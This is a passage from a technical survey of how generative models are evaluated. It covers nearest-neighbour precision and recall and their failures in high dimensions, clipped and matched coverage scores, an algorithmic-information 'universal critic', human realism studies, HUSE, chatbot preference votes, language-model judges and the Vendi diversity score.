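2. Have few adjustable settings, with clear effects.
3. Need no more data than users have. The threshold in the tests is 1,000 real items.
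4. Have clear lower and upper bounds.
5. Ignore changes that don't affect quality, such as converting a column from meters to feet.
6. Run in reasonable time.

All twelve metrics are fast enough, so the tests cover only the other five requirements. A program checks whether each metric meets the criteria. The purpose criterion usually concerns the shape of a curve. For example, a score might have to peak where the two distributions match and be at least 0.2 lower at both extremes. The bounds criterion is stricter and usually requires a score within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Most tests use 1,000 real and 1,000 generated items and average ten repeats. Many have versions in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a metric must pass all of them.

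The metrics form six pairs, each with one score for fidelity and one for diversity. The familiar pairs are nearest-neighbor precision and recall, Density and Coverage, and the integrated scores $IP_\alpha$ and $IR_\beta$. Precision cover and recall cover count a ball only if it contains several items. Probabilistic precision and recall replace the hard edge of each ball with a probability that falls with distance. Symmetric precision and recall address a problem with spheres, explained below.

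| Test | Fidelity metrics that pass | Diversity metrics that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian shifted away from another | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same shift, with one outlier added | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A model drops nine of ten modes, one at a time | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| One wide Gaussian covers two real modes | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A sphere that is too small or too large | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| One dimension differs among many identical ones | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
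| Whole numbers against unrounded numbers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| A stable score above 1,000 items | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The last row shows the data criterion and the others show the purpose criterion. In total, the paper applied 30 criteria to each metric. Density met 18, and the other eleven metrics each met between 9 and 13.

The wide-Gaussian test is called "mode collapse" in the paper, but its model covers both real modes and the gap between them rather than concentrating on a few kinds of item. A diversity score could pass by staying level, because the model still covers both modes, or by falling, because fewer outputs land near either mode. To pass, a score had to behave the same way in every number of dimensions, and none of the six did.

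Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can support an absolute verdict, such as "this model is good". In 64 dimensions, the best attainable $IP_\alpha$ was about 0.5, a value that indicates bad data in fewer dimensions. For relative comparisons, they recommend choosing metrics based on the user's concerns. For example, they recommend nearest-neighbor precision, probabilistic precision and probabilistic recall to users worried about dropped or invented modes, but advise users worried about outliers to avoid nearest-neighbor precision, nearest-neighbor recall and symmetric precision. If several metrics are suitable, they recommend computing all of them and checking whether the results agree.

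### Differences that distance hides

Nearly all of these metrics depend on Euclidean distances between items, which add up the differences in every dimension. In the test with one differing dimension, the real data are standard Gaussian in every dimension, and the generated data differ only in the first, where their mean is 6. A threshold of 3 on that dimension alone would separate real from generated items with 99.9 percent accuracy.

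With 1,000 further dimensions, the squared distance between two real items averages 2,002, with a standard deviation of about 89. Between a real and a generated item, it averages 2,038. The shift of 6 adds only 36, less than half a standard deviation, so it hardly affects which items are nearest neighbors. $IP_\alpha$ and $IR_\beta$ came closest to passing. Räisä and colleagues suspect this is because computing these metrics involves training a network on the real data before measuring distances.

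The sample-size test uses two cubes with sides of length 1, shifted along every axis so that they share 20 percent of their volume. Precision and recall should therefore both be 0.2. In one dimension, the cubes are intervals that overlap by 0.2. In 64 dimensions, they must overlap by 0.975 along every side, since $0.975^{64}\approx0.2$. One cube is then shifted from the other by a total distance of only 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart. The cubes therefore look almost identical when compared by distances between points, although 80 percent of each lies outside the other. None of the metrics came close to the theoretical value, and their scores kept changing as both samples grew from 1,000 to 10,000 items.

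High dimensions also produce hubs, items that are among the nearest neighbors of many others. According to *GICDM* (2026), which proposes a correction, generated hubs inflate coverage scores because each counts as close to many real items. Other regions are blind spots, where generated items get no credit for fidelity.

### Too small a sphere and too large a sphere

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, found that nearest-neighbor scores can depend more on the direction of an error than on its size. Suppose the real items lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated items on the surface of a sphere of radius $r$ with the same center. Unless $r=1$, the two surfaces don't touch, so precision and recall should both be zero.

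In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two real items is therefore about $1+1=2$, even for near neighbors, because no practical sample is large enough to contain really close ones. The squared distance between a real and a generated item is about $1+r^2$, and between two generated items about $2r^2$. This determines which balls contain what:

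| Score | Squared radius of the balls | Squared distance to the other set | Score is high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Coverage | 2 | $1+r^2$ | $r<1$ |
| Recall | $2r^2$ | $1+r^2$ | $r>1$ |

With enough dimensions, a model with $r=0.5$ therefore has precision near 1 and one with $r=1.1$ has precision near 0, although the second is five times closer to the real data. Recall has the opposite bias. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove both limits when the sample size grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions. Unlimited data would remove the problem. In the tests by Räisä and colleagues, the same geometry can raise Density to about 200, the maximum for 1,000 real items and $k=5$, because every generated item lies in every real ball.

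Real images show a similar effect. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed changed the contrast of training photographs from two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of small everyday scenes, and compared them with unaltered test photographs. Washed-out pictures with 40 percent of the original contrast had higher precision than those with normal or increased contrast. Overexposed pictures with double the contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although both sets contained the same variety of subjects.

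Their fix combines scores with opposite biases. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and Coverage. Symmetric precision is the lower of precision and a complementary score, the share of generated items whose own balls contain a real item. On the spheres, one score in each pair is always low when $r$ is wrong, so the minimum is low whether $r$ is too small or too large. Both symmetric scores also stayed below 0.5 for the washed-out and overexposed pictures. But symmetric precision failed all the mode-dropping tests because it reacted to the loss of diversity, when it should have stayed level because every output was still realistic.

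### Objections to the tests

Räisä and colleagues consider the objection that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple distributions isolate one problem at a time and have known answers, and that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. Tests on such distributions show that the metrics can fail, but not how often they fail on embeddings of photographs. The contrast experiment is better evidence on that point.

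Another objection is that some tests may be irrelevant or wrong. They reply that every metric fails so many tests that removing a few wouldn't rescue it. This seems right, but at least two of the tests require opposite results in similar situations. In the sphere test, fidelity should be low when the generated sphere is too small. In another test, a Gaussian with too small a standard deviation should have high fidelity, because it lies inside the real distribution. In 64 dimensions, nearly all the real items, drawn from a standard Gaussian, lie about 8 units from the center, while the narrowest generated ones lie about 2.5 units from it. Both tests therefore place generated items well inside a shell of real ones, and no fidelity metric passed the purpose criterion of both. Whether items near the center are realistic depends on whether realism means high density or typicality, as with the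 sequence of 1,000 heads.

They agree with the last objection, that a metric can be useful without being perfect, and don't want reviewers to reject new metrics for failing a test. They argue that users need to know which failures could affect their own data.

### Capping the influence of each item

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion respond to the lack of absolute meaning. Their fidelity score, Clipped Density, changes Density in three ways:

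1. No ball around a real item may have a radius above the median radius.
2. No generated item may contribute more than 1 to the average.
3. The result is divided by the score that the real items get when compared with one another, and capped at 1.

In the earlier example with real items at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the median radius is 1. The ball around the outlier at 10 shrinks to cover 9 to 11, so a generated item at 15 no longer counts as realistic. A generated item at 1 contributes 1 instead of 3, so it can't make up for bad items elsewhere.

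Clipped Coverage asks how full each real item's ball is. If $m_i$ generated items lie in the ball of real item $i$, the raw score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\Big(\frac{m_i}{k},\,1\Big)$$

Salvy and colleagues calculate the average unscaled Clipped Coverage score for a set in which a share $x$ of the outputs lies outside every ball and the rest are draws from the real distribution. They then rescale the score so that such a set gets $1-x$. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the outputs cover the data as well as a set with 80 percent real draws and 20 percent outputs outside every ball.

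The caps matter in practice. The flow model RESFLOW, trained on CIFAR-10, had a Density of 2.47, the highest of 13 models, while the diffusion model PFGM++ had 0.65. For RESFLOW, 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained no generated images, but four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centered on odd photographs of a very gray ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse that seemed to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. Clipped Density was 0.00 for RESFLOW and 0.39 for PFGM++.

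A score of 0.39 is equivalent to that of a set in which 61 percent of the images are bad, but it doesn't show that 61 percent of the generated images are broken. Salvy and colleagues checked this equivalence mainly by mixing real images with pure noise, and a good generator's faults are subtler. A perfect score can also mislead. With guidance, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 reached a Clipped Density of 1.00 on ImageNet, and would have exceeded it without the final cap, because guidance steers the model away from unusual images. Still, on three of four datasets, both clipped scores had correlations above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. Neither score correlated significantly on the fourth, a set of faces.

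On the 2025 tests, the gain was small. In a rerun by Salvy and colleagues, Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 criteria, compared with 17 for Density (one fewer than in the original run), and Clipped Coverage passed 14, compared with 13 for Coverage. Clipped Coverage did pass the purpose criterion of the wide-Gaussian test, which all six earlier diversity metrics had failed. Both clipped scores still failed the tests with one differing dimension, rounded numbers and changing sample size. Capping limits the influence of outliers but can't recover differences that the distances don't show. Salvy and colleagues consider some of Clipped Coverage's failures unfair, including one where it scored 0.947 against a threshold of 0.95. Seven verdicts on the older metrics changed in the rerun because the original program drew different random numbers in each session, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence.

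### Matching items one to one

Coverage also lets one generated item account for many real ones, a weakness that *CADMA* (2026) addresses. Suppose the real items are again 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a model generates 1, 50, 51 and 52. With $k=1$, the generated item at 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2, so Coverage is 0.75 even though the other three outputs are far from the data.

*CADMA* pairs real items with generated items, using each item at most once. A pair is allowed only if the generated item lies in the real item's ball, whose radius may not exceed the average. A standard algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. Dividing that number by the number of real items gives the score, here called matched coverage. In the example, the item at 1 can be paired only once, so matched coverage is 0.25.

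Two further scores describe the unpaired items. The dropping score, 0.5 here, is the share of real items that have a generated item in their ball but no partner. The collapse score, 0 here, counts generated items that lie in a real ball but have no partner. If a kind of item is missing altogether, matched coverage falls but the dropping score doesn't rise, so this "dropping" is narrower than the mode dropping described earlier.

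The authors compared nine scores in four tests, in which they gradually moved outputs into one mode or replaced them with outliers. They took a straight line as the correct answer and measured each score's average distance from it:

| Score | Gaussians, one mode | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched coverage | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
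| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |

*CADMA* designed these tests itself, partly following earlier work, and its choice of correct answer affects the measured errors. The straight line is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the value at which precision and recall are equal on the 2018 curve. Matched coverage estimates the same quantity. That quantity would be about 0.55 for the unbalanced model that makes 70 percent A, and about 0.5 for the flawed model, which makes every kind but breaks half its items, although the flawed model's maximum recall is 1. Coverage measures only whether the outputs reach each real item's neighborhood, so part of its large error comes from estimating a different quantity. Matched coverage has a small lead over Clipped Coverage, which has nearly the same target, and Clipped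 Coverage did better in one of the four tests.

The extra scores are probably more useful than the small gain in accuracy. On ImageNet, raising the guidance of DiT-XL/2 from 1.5 to 4 increased the collapse score from 0.042 to 0.145, showing that more outputs were crowding into the same regions. Matched coverage also rose, from 0.786 to 0.826, so a reader who looked only at that score would conclude that the model had become more diverse.

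Pairing doesn't check whether the outputs in a region differ from one another. In the number-line example, a model that produced four copies of 1 would have a matched coverage of 0.75, because three of the copies could be paired with 0, 1 and 2. The method also needs equal numbers of real and generated items, and its authors have tested it mainly on images. Small values of $k$ give low scores even when the two distributions match. The authors used $k=70$ in the four tests but $k=20$ for ImageNet, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

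### What to report

A precision score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. For the same 50,000 faces from a latent diffusion model, Salvy and colleagues computed a precision of 0.74, a probabilistic precision of 0.72, a symmetric precision of 0.33 and a precision cover of 0.18. *CADMA* reports a precision of 0.43 for the same model, using the same public collection of generated faces and the same embedding network, but with 70,000 images per set instead of 50,000 and, at least for recall, $k=3$ instead of 5. A smaller $k$ gives smaller balls, which lower precision, so the difference in $k$ may explain part of the gap.

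Anyone who publishes precision and recall scores should therefore report the exact metric, the embedding network, $k$, and the numbers of real and generated items. Räisä and colleagues advise checking how much the scores change with sample size if decisions about the data, such as how to treat records with missing values, could affect that size.

The report should also include the score of held-out real data, calculated with the same settings and number of items as the model's output, to show roughly what a perfect model would score. With nearest-neighbor recall in 64 dimensions, held-out data might score only 0.67, so a model's recall of 0.65 would be close to perfect. If held-out data scored 0.97, the same recall would be poor. A model that scores clearly above held-out data is probably overproducing typical items or copying the reference set.

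## Judging the quality of single outputs

Precision and recall describe a set of outputs, but users usually want to know whether a single output is good. A good output may be realistic (it looks like a genuine item), valid (it obeys the rules of its domain), correct (it is true or solves the problem) or appealing (people like it). An output can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a convincing photograph may contain a shadow that points toward the sun, and a fluent, neatly formatted answer may be wrong.

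Programs can often check validity and correctness, for example by counting the bonds on each atom of a molecule or by running generated code. Realism is harder to define because it compares a single output with the reference distribution, which describes many items. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) calls an item realistic if it is a plausible sample from the reference distribution $P$. By this definition, a handwritten digit is realistic if $P$ describes MNIST but not if $P$ describes photographs.

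### Why probability and typicality fail

An item's probability under $P$ is a poor measure of how realistic it is. As the biased coin showed, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. For continuous data, this measure also depends on how the data are represented. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, the density is highest at zero, so the shortest waits would count as the most realistic. Replacing each time $x$ with $e^{-x}$ gives every value the same density, although the waits themselves haven't changed.

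A test that counts heads would reject the sequence of 1,000 heads. But testing for every exact pattern would reject every sequence, because each sequence has some exact pattern and the probability of any one pattern is tiny.

Typicality is a more careful criterion, which requires $-\log P(x)$ to be close to its average value, the entropy. When the data have many dimensions, nearly all real items pass, and the 1,000 heads from a biased coin fail. But many unrealistic items also pass. All sequences of the same length from a fair coin have the same probability, so 1,000 heads in a row are typical. If $P$ is Gaussian white noise, the density depends only on the overall size of the pixel values, so a picture of a face would pass after adjusting its contrast.

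Theis traces both failures to the same mistake. Probability and typicality describe an item on the assumption that it came from $P$, but the evaluator is trying to find out whether it did.

### The universal critic

The proposed alternative comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of data:

$$U(x)=-\log_2 P(x)-K(x)$$

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. $U$ is the length of $x$ in a code built for $P$, minus $K(x)$, so it measures how many bits the best possible description saves over that code. If $x$ came from $P$, the saving should be almost zero, so lower values of $U$ mean more realism. Theis calls $U$ a universal critic, and mathematicians call it randomness deficiency.

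For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the entropy of 1,000 tosses is 971 bits. We assume that a program for a simple pattern needs about 50 bits.

| 1,000 tosses | $-\log_2 P$ | $K$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 737 | about 50 | about 687 |
| 600 heads, then 400 tails | 971 | about 50 | about 921 |
| Irregular mix with 600 heads | 971 | about 971 | about 0 |

The first sequence has the highest probability, and the second and third are equally typical. Only the critic identifies the third as the realistic one.

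False alarms are rare with a fair coin. There are $2^{1000}$ sequences of 1,000 tosses but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 can have a $U$ above 10.

The same reasoning applies to images. A photograph model gives a blank gray image a high probability, but a very short program can draw one, so $U$ is large. White noise has no short description, but a code built for photographs uses even more bits to encode it, so $U$ is large again.

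Nobody can compute $K$ in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop. The size of any compressed file, plus the fixed length of the decompression program, does give an upper bound on $K$. Theis cites earlier work on outlier detection that replaced $K$ with the size of a file in PNG or a similar format. Image models sometimes assign higher probability to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to images like those they were trained on, and correcting for file size almost eliminated this problem. It is an open question whether a computable substitute would remain reliable as a training target, since a generator would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

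A stored training photograph passes the critic's test because its shortest description is about as long as that of any other photograph. This agrees with common sense, since nobody could tell from a single picture whether the copyist or the ideal model had produced it.

### From one output to a batch

The copying becomes visible when the critic receives several outputs together, because a short description can exploit whatever they have in common. For batches of $B$ independent outputs from a model with distribution $Q$, Theis shows that the average value of the critic per output satisfies

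$$\frac1B\,\mathbb E\big[U(x_1,\dots,x_B)\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac1B\log\frac1{\pi_Q}$$

where $\log(1/\pi_Q)$ is the cost of describing the model itself. With larger batches, that cost matters less, and the critic approaches the KL divergence from the model to the data.

In the example with kinds A, B, C and D, the narrow model makes only flawless items of kind A. A code built for $P$ uses two bits per item to name its kind, while a description of the batch can state once that every item is an A. This saves only two bits on one output, too little to notice, but 200 bits on a hundred. Detecting the copyist takes more outputs because the description has to include the stored items. If a batch of 10,000 outputs repeats each of 1,000 items about ten times, listing each item once and referring back to it makes the description much shorter.

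Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, review the theory of critics that judge outputs in batches, as applied to compression programs that discard detail and fill in plausible replacements. They describe simple critics that each check one property, such as the longest run of heads, which should be around 10 in 1,000 fair coin tosses. With a batch size of one, the critic judges a single output, while with a very large batch it effectively judges the whole distribution.

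If the restored signals must match the real distribution exactly, the compressor and decompressor may need to share far more random bits than the compressed file contains. But Hamdi and Gündüz report a proof that they need no shared randomness when the critics are algorithmic tests and the batch does not grow exponentially with the length of the signal. This may explain why practical compressors seem to work without it. The proof assumes that the symbols in a signal are independent, which is not true of images, but it suggests that matching a whole distribution can be a stricter requirement than any viewer could check.

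### A large study of human judgment

Theis compares human raters to a critic with limited memory, because they usually see a stream of images and would notice a repeated one. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models trained on four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. On each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or from the training data, and judged whether it was real or fake. A model's score was the human error rate, the share of images that participants classified wrongly.

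Diffusion models fooled people more often than any other type of model on every dataset except faces, where they performed about as well as GANs, but FID often ranked GANs above them. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score that used Inception embeddings correlated strongly with the human error rate. Precision, which is supposed to measure fidelity, was unreliable even with better embeddings.

FID also measures variety, so diffusion models could in principle have scored worse because their images were less varied. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by measuring the variety within each category. GigaGAN, a GAN, was further from the variety of real images than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID. They also tested whether people mistake unusual pictures for fake ones, which would penalize varied models, and found no sign of it. That left the Inception network as the most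 likely cause of the diffusion models' worse scores. Maps of which parts of an image influenced FID on face datasets showed that Inception mostly responded to things outside the face.

Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from a large image collection without labels, largely restored the agreement with human judgments. The resulting score, FD-DINOv2, uses the same formula as FID, so it still combines quality and diversity. A diffusion model with strong guidance fooled people more often than the same model with weak guidance, but had a worse FD-DINOv2 because its images were less diverse. The strongly guided model's score was still very good, so Stein and colleagues concluded that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to quality than to diversity.

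### Image scores since 2023

Researchers now often report FD-DINOv2 alongside FID. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) does so because FD-DINOv2 agrees better with human judgment, and *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, uses it by default. *GPIC* also found that the score depends on the version of DINOv2. Most versions give lower scores when they include extra inputs called registers, although the ranking of the generative models hardly changes. Nobody has yet tested whether the versions with registers agree better with human judgment.

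A newer difficulty is that some generators use DINOv2 themselves. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested its method on three generators. The method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine comparisons and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was on SeFi-Image, which generates in a space built on DINOv2 features. There, the method's CMMD was 0.602, worse than the original sampler's 0.559. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator.

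Direct comparisons with real photographs remain informative. The fine-tuned generators of Yang and colleagues have a better FID than real photographs, but people shown pairs of images preferred the photographs more often, even against the best of these generators.

Vashist and colleagues score a single image by the distance from its embedding to that of the nearest real image. In their examples, images at larger distances look worse. Averaging the distances gives the fidelity half of a measure they call Chamfer distance. They added increasing amounts of distortion to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the clean versions. Precision stayed at 1.00 throughout, while the fidelity distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0. Precision was likely to miss the distortion in this test because the real set contained the clean original of every distorted picture. The new measure also has a weakness, because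 an exact copy of a real image has a distance of zero, the best possible score.

### Natural to people, impossible in physics

Generative models might serve as judges of realism. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested this with 25 image and video generators. People rated the naturalness of prepared pictures rather than the generators' outputs. The study compared these ratings with each model's prediction error on the same pictures. This error is a rough substitute for $-\log P$.

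One set of pictures used the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to see if the whole face is upside down. The other set contained computer-rendered scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or light directions. There were 280 pairs of faces and 288 pairs of scenes, each with an original and an altered version. The altered versions rearranged parts of the picture without adding or removing objects. Each face received about 36 ratings and each scene about 26, on a scale from 1 to 5.

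A model's error on a single picture correlated only weakly with how natural people found it, with medians between −0.20 and 0.24. The increase in error from the original to the altered version correlated better with the drop in human ratings, with a median of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes. The best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. Part of this correlation came from broad differences between conditions, such as upright and inverted faces. Within conditions, the medians were 0.41 for faces and 0.27 for scenes.

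This pattern fits the universal critic well. Rearranging a picture changes its complexity $K$ very little, so $K$ nearly cancels when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. A single picture's score still includes the effect of complexity. In a separate check, Fukiage found that deleting a shadow could lower a model's error, although it made the scene physically wrong.

People didn't judge the scenes strictly by physics. They noticed a wrong shadow under a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way it faces, but tolerated one under an object without such landmarks. The models showed similar tolerance. However, people reacted much more strongly than the models to reflections of the wrong color. Larger models reacted more strongly to reflection errors in general, but they agreed no better with people. An evaluator who needs physically correct images, perhaps to train a robot,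 therefore can't rely on ratings of naturalness. An artist has little reason to care about physical errors that no viewer would notice.

### What a rater can't see

A rater can recognize a broken output but can't see what a model never produces. In the small world, every output of the narrow model looks genuine, so a rater who doesn't know the model can only guess which items are real, and would have the same error rate with the ideal model. After seeing many outputs, the rater might notice that everything is an A, but would still miss finer omissions, such as an unusual turn of phrase that the model never uses.

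*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities. It starts with the best possible classifier for telling real sentences from generated ones, given equal numbers of both. Twice this classifier's error rate is 1 if the two distributions match and 0 if they don't overlap. That value is also the precision and recall at the point on the 2018 precision-recall curve where the two are equal.

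The best classifier for telling real sentences from generated ones needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability under the reference distribution and its probability under the model. It labels the sentence real when the reference probability is larger. The model provides its own probability, and Hashimoto and colleagues approximated the reference probability by asking 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical the sentence was. On short Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

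The method, called HUSE, plots 100 human and 100 generated sentences by these two numbers and labels each one by a vote of its 16 nearest neighbors. HUSE is twice the error rate of these votes. Repeating the calculation with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, a score for quality. The diversity score is

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

With perfect estimates, the narrow model would have a HUSE-Q of 1. Its probabilities for B, C and D would be zero, so the classifier would err only on real A's, which make up an eighth of all the items. HUSE and HUSE-D would both be 0.25.

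Hashimoto and colleagues used HUSE to study temperature, a setting that makes a language model favor its most probable words when it is below 1:

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Ratings alone would have favored the lower temperature, but HUSE fell in both tasks because the model had almost stopped producing some things that people write. For example, at a temperature of 0.7, the model gave a very low probability to a human-written headline about a football team shaking up its "front office", an unusual way to refer to its president and general manager.

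The language models in this experiment are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. HUSE's main drawbacks are that it needs the model's probabilities and about 4,000 ratings for each model and setting. With enough data, it can only overestimate the ideal classifier's error, so a low HUSE means the model has a fault, but a model with a high HUSE may have one too.

### Preference votes

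The most visible human evaluations of chatbots record which of two answers people prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes from the website Chatbot Arena to study rising standards among users, and describes how the site collected them. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and sees the models' names only after voting. The site uses the votes to produce a public ranking.

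These votes measure appeal, which depends on presentation as well as content. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. It found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable association with votes after accounting for other features of style. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and better models may write in a richer style, so this doesn't prove that voters are superficial. An earlier analysis that adjusted a ranking for length and formatting had the same ambiguity.

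A small lead in a vote-based ranking also means little, because a few votes can reverse it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change which models came top, and it cites related work in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million had a significant effect. Chatbot Arena tells developers when testing begins and under what alias, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns could make manipulation easier.

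Votes, like ratings, don't measure diversity. A model that gave every visitor the same excellent poem about autumn would win as often as one that wrote a different excellent poem each time.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to compare the answers, because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

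$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. The gap between these scores and the raw percentages seems too large to be due to chance agreement alone, since 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. Part of the gap may come from ties, because the raw percentages leave out comparisons that people scored as ties.

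A judge's agreement with preferences on MT-Bench was a poor guide to whether it could recognize correct answers. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took the top two places on both. Developers should therefore test a judge on the property that matters for their task, such as appeal or correctness.

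A model judge can be consistent and still be biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always gave the same verdicts, but each favored answers in one position. Qwen chose that position about 69 percent of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. Developers can reduce the bias by running every comparison in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties.

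Earlier studies found that model judges favor long answers. In this test, the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, all the judges used the same prompt, so the bias could return with a different one.

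## Measuring variety without reference data

Recall and Coverage measure variety by comparing a model's outputs with real data, but that comparison isn't always possible or useful. Nobody has a complete set of good plots for a detective story. An engineer looking for a new material may have plenty of data on existing materials but doesn't want to reproduce their distribution. Variety still matters in both cases. Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, point out that designs that do well in simulation may fail in the laboratory, so a set of structurally different candidates raises the chance that at least one works.

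In these cases, evaluators measure internal variety. They need only the outputs and a rule for deciding how similar two outputs are.

### Four common measures

Mean pairwise distance is the most popular choice. If $k(x_i,x_j)$ is the similarity of two outputs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then for $n$ outputs it is

$$1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n k(x_i,x_j)$$

Two older measures for text count word sequences. Distinct-n divides the number of different sequences of $n$ words by the total number. The captions "a dog runs on grass" and "a dog sleeps on grass" contain eight two-word sequences, six of them different, so their score is 0.75. Self-BLEU compares each output with all the others using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences from machine translation, and averages the results. A lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

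Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that both of these measures capture only surface variation. "A dog runs on grass" and "the puppy sprints across the lawn" describe the same scene, but they get a perfect distinct-2 score of 1 because they share no two-word sequence.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a fourth measure from ecology. Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. A habitat with ten equally common species scores 10, and one where a single species dominates scores only a little above 1. Generated outputs don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi Score works from similarities instead. It arranges the similarities of all pairs in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$, and calculates

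$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

For a suitable similarity function, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the species' shares. We can read the score as the effective number of distinct items in the sample. It is 1 if all the outputs are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. Since the score can't exceed $n$, scores are comparable only between samples of the same size.

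### The small world again

In the world of four equally common kinds, let two items have a similarity of 1 if they are the same kind and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of each kind in the output. The narrow model has one eigenvalue of 1, so it scores 1, while the ideal model has four eigenvalues of 1/4, so it scores 4.

| Model | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
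| Narrow (only A) | 1 | 0 |
| Unbalanced (70 percent A) | 2.6 | 0.48 |
| Ideal | 4 | 0.75 |
| Copyist | 4 | 0.75 |
| Flawed, broken items count as one further kind | 4 | 0.69 |
| Flawed, every broken item counts as its own kind | 89 | 0.94 |

The last two rows show the danger of measuring variety alone. Half of the flawed model's output is broken. If all the broken items count as a fifth kind, the model's Vendi Score equals the ideal model's. If each item is broken differently and counts as its own kind, 1,000 outputs score 89, more than 20 times the ideal model's score. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality.

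*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a whole family, which ecologists know as Hill numbers:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q=\Big(\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

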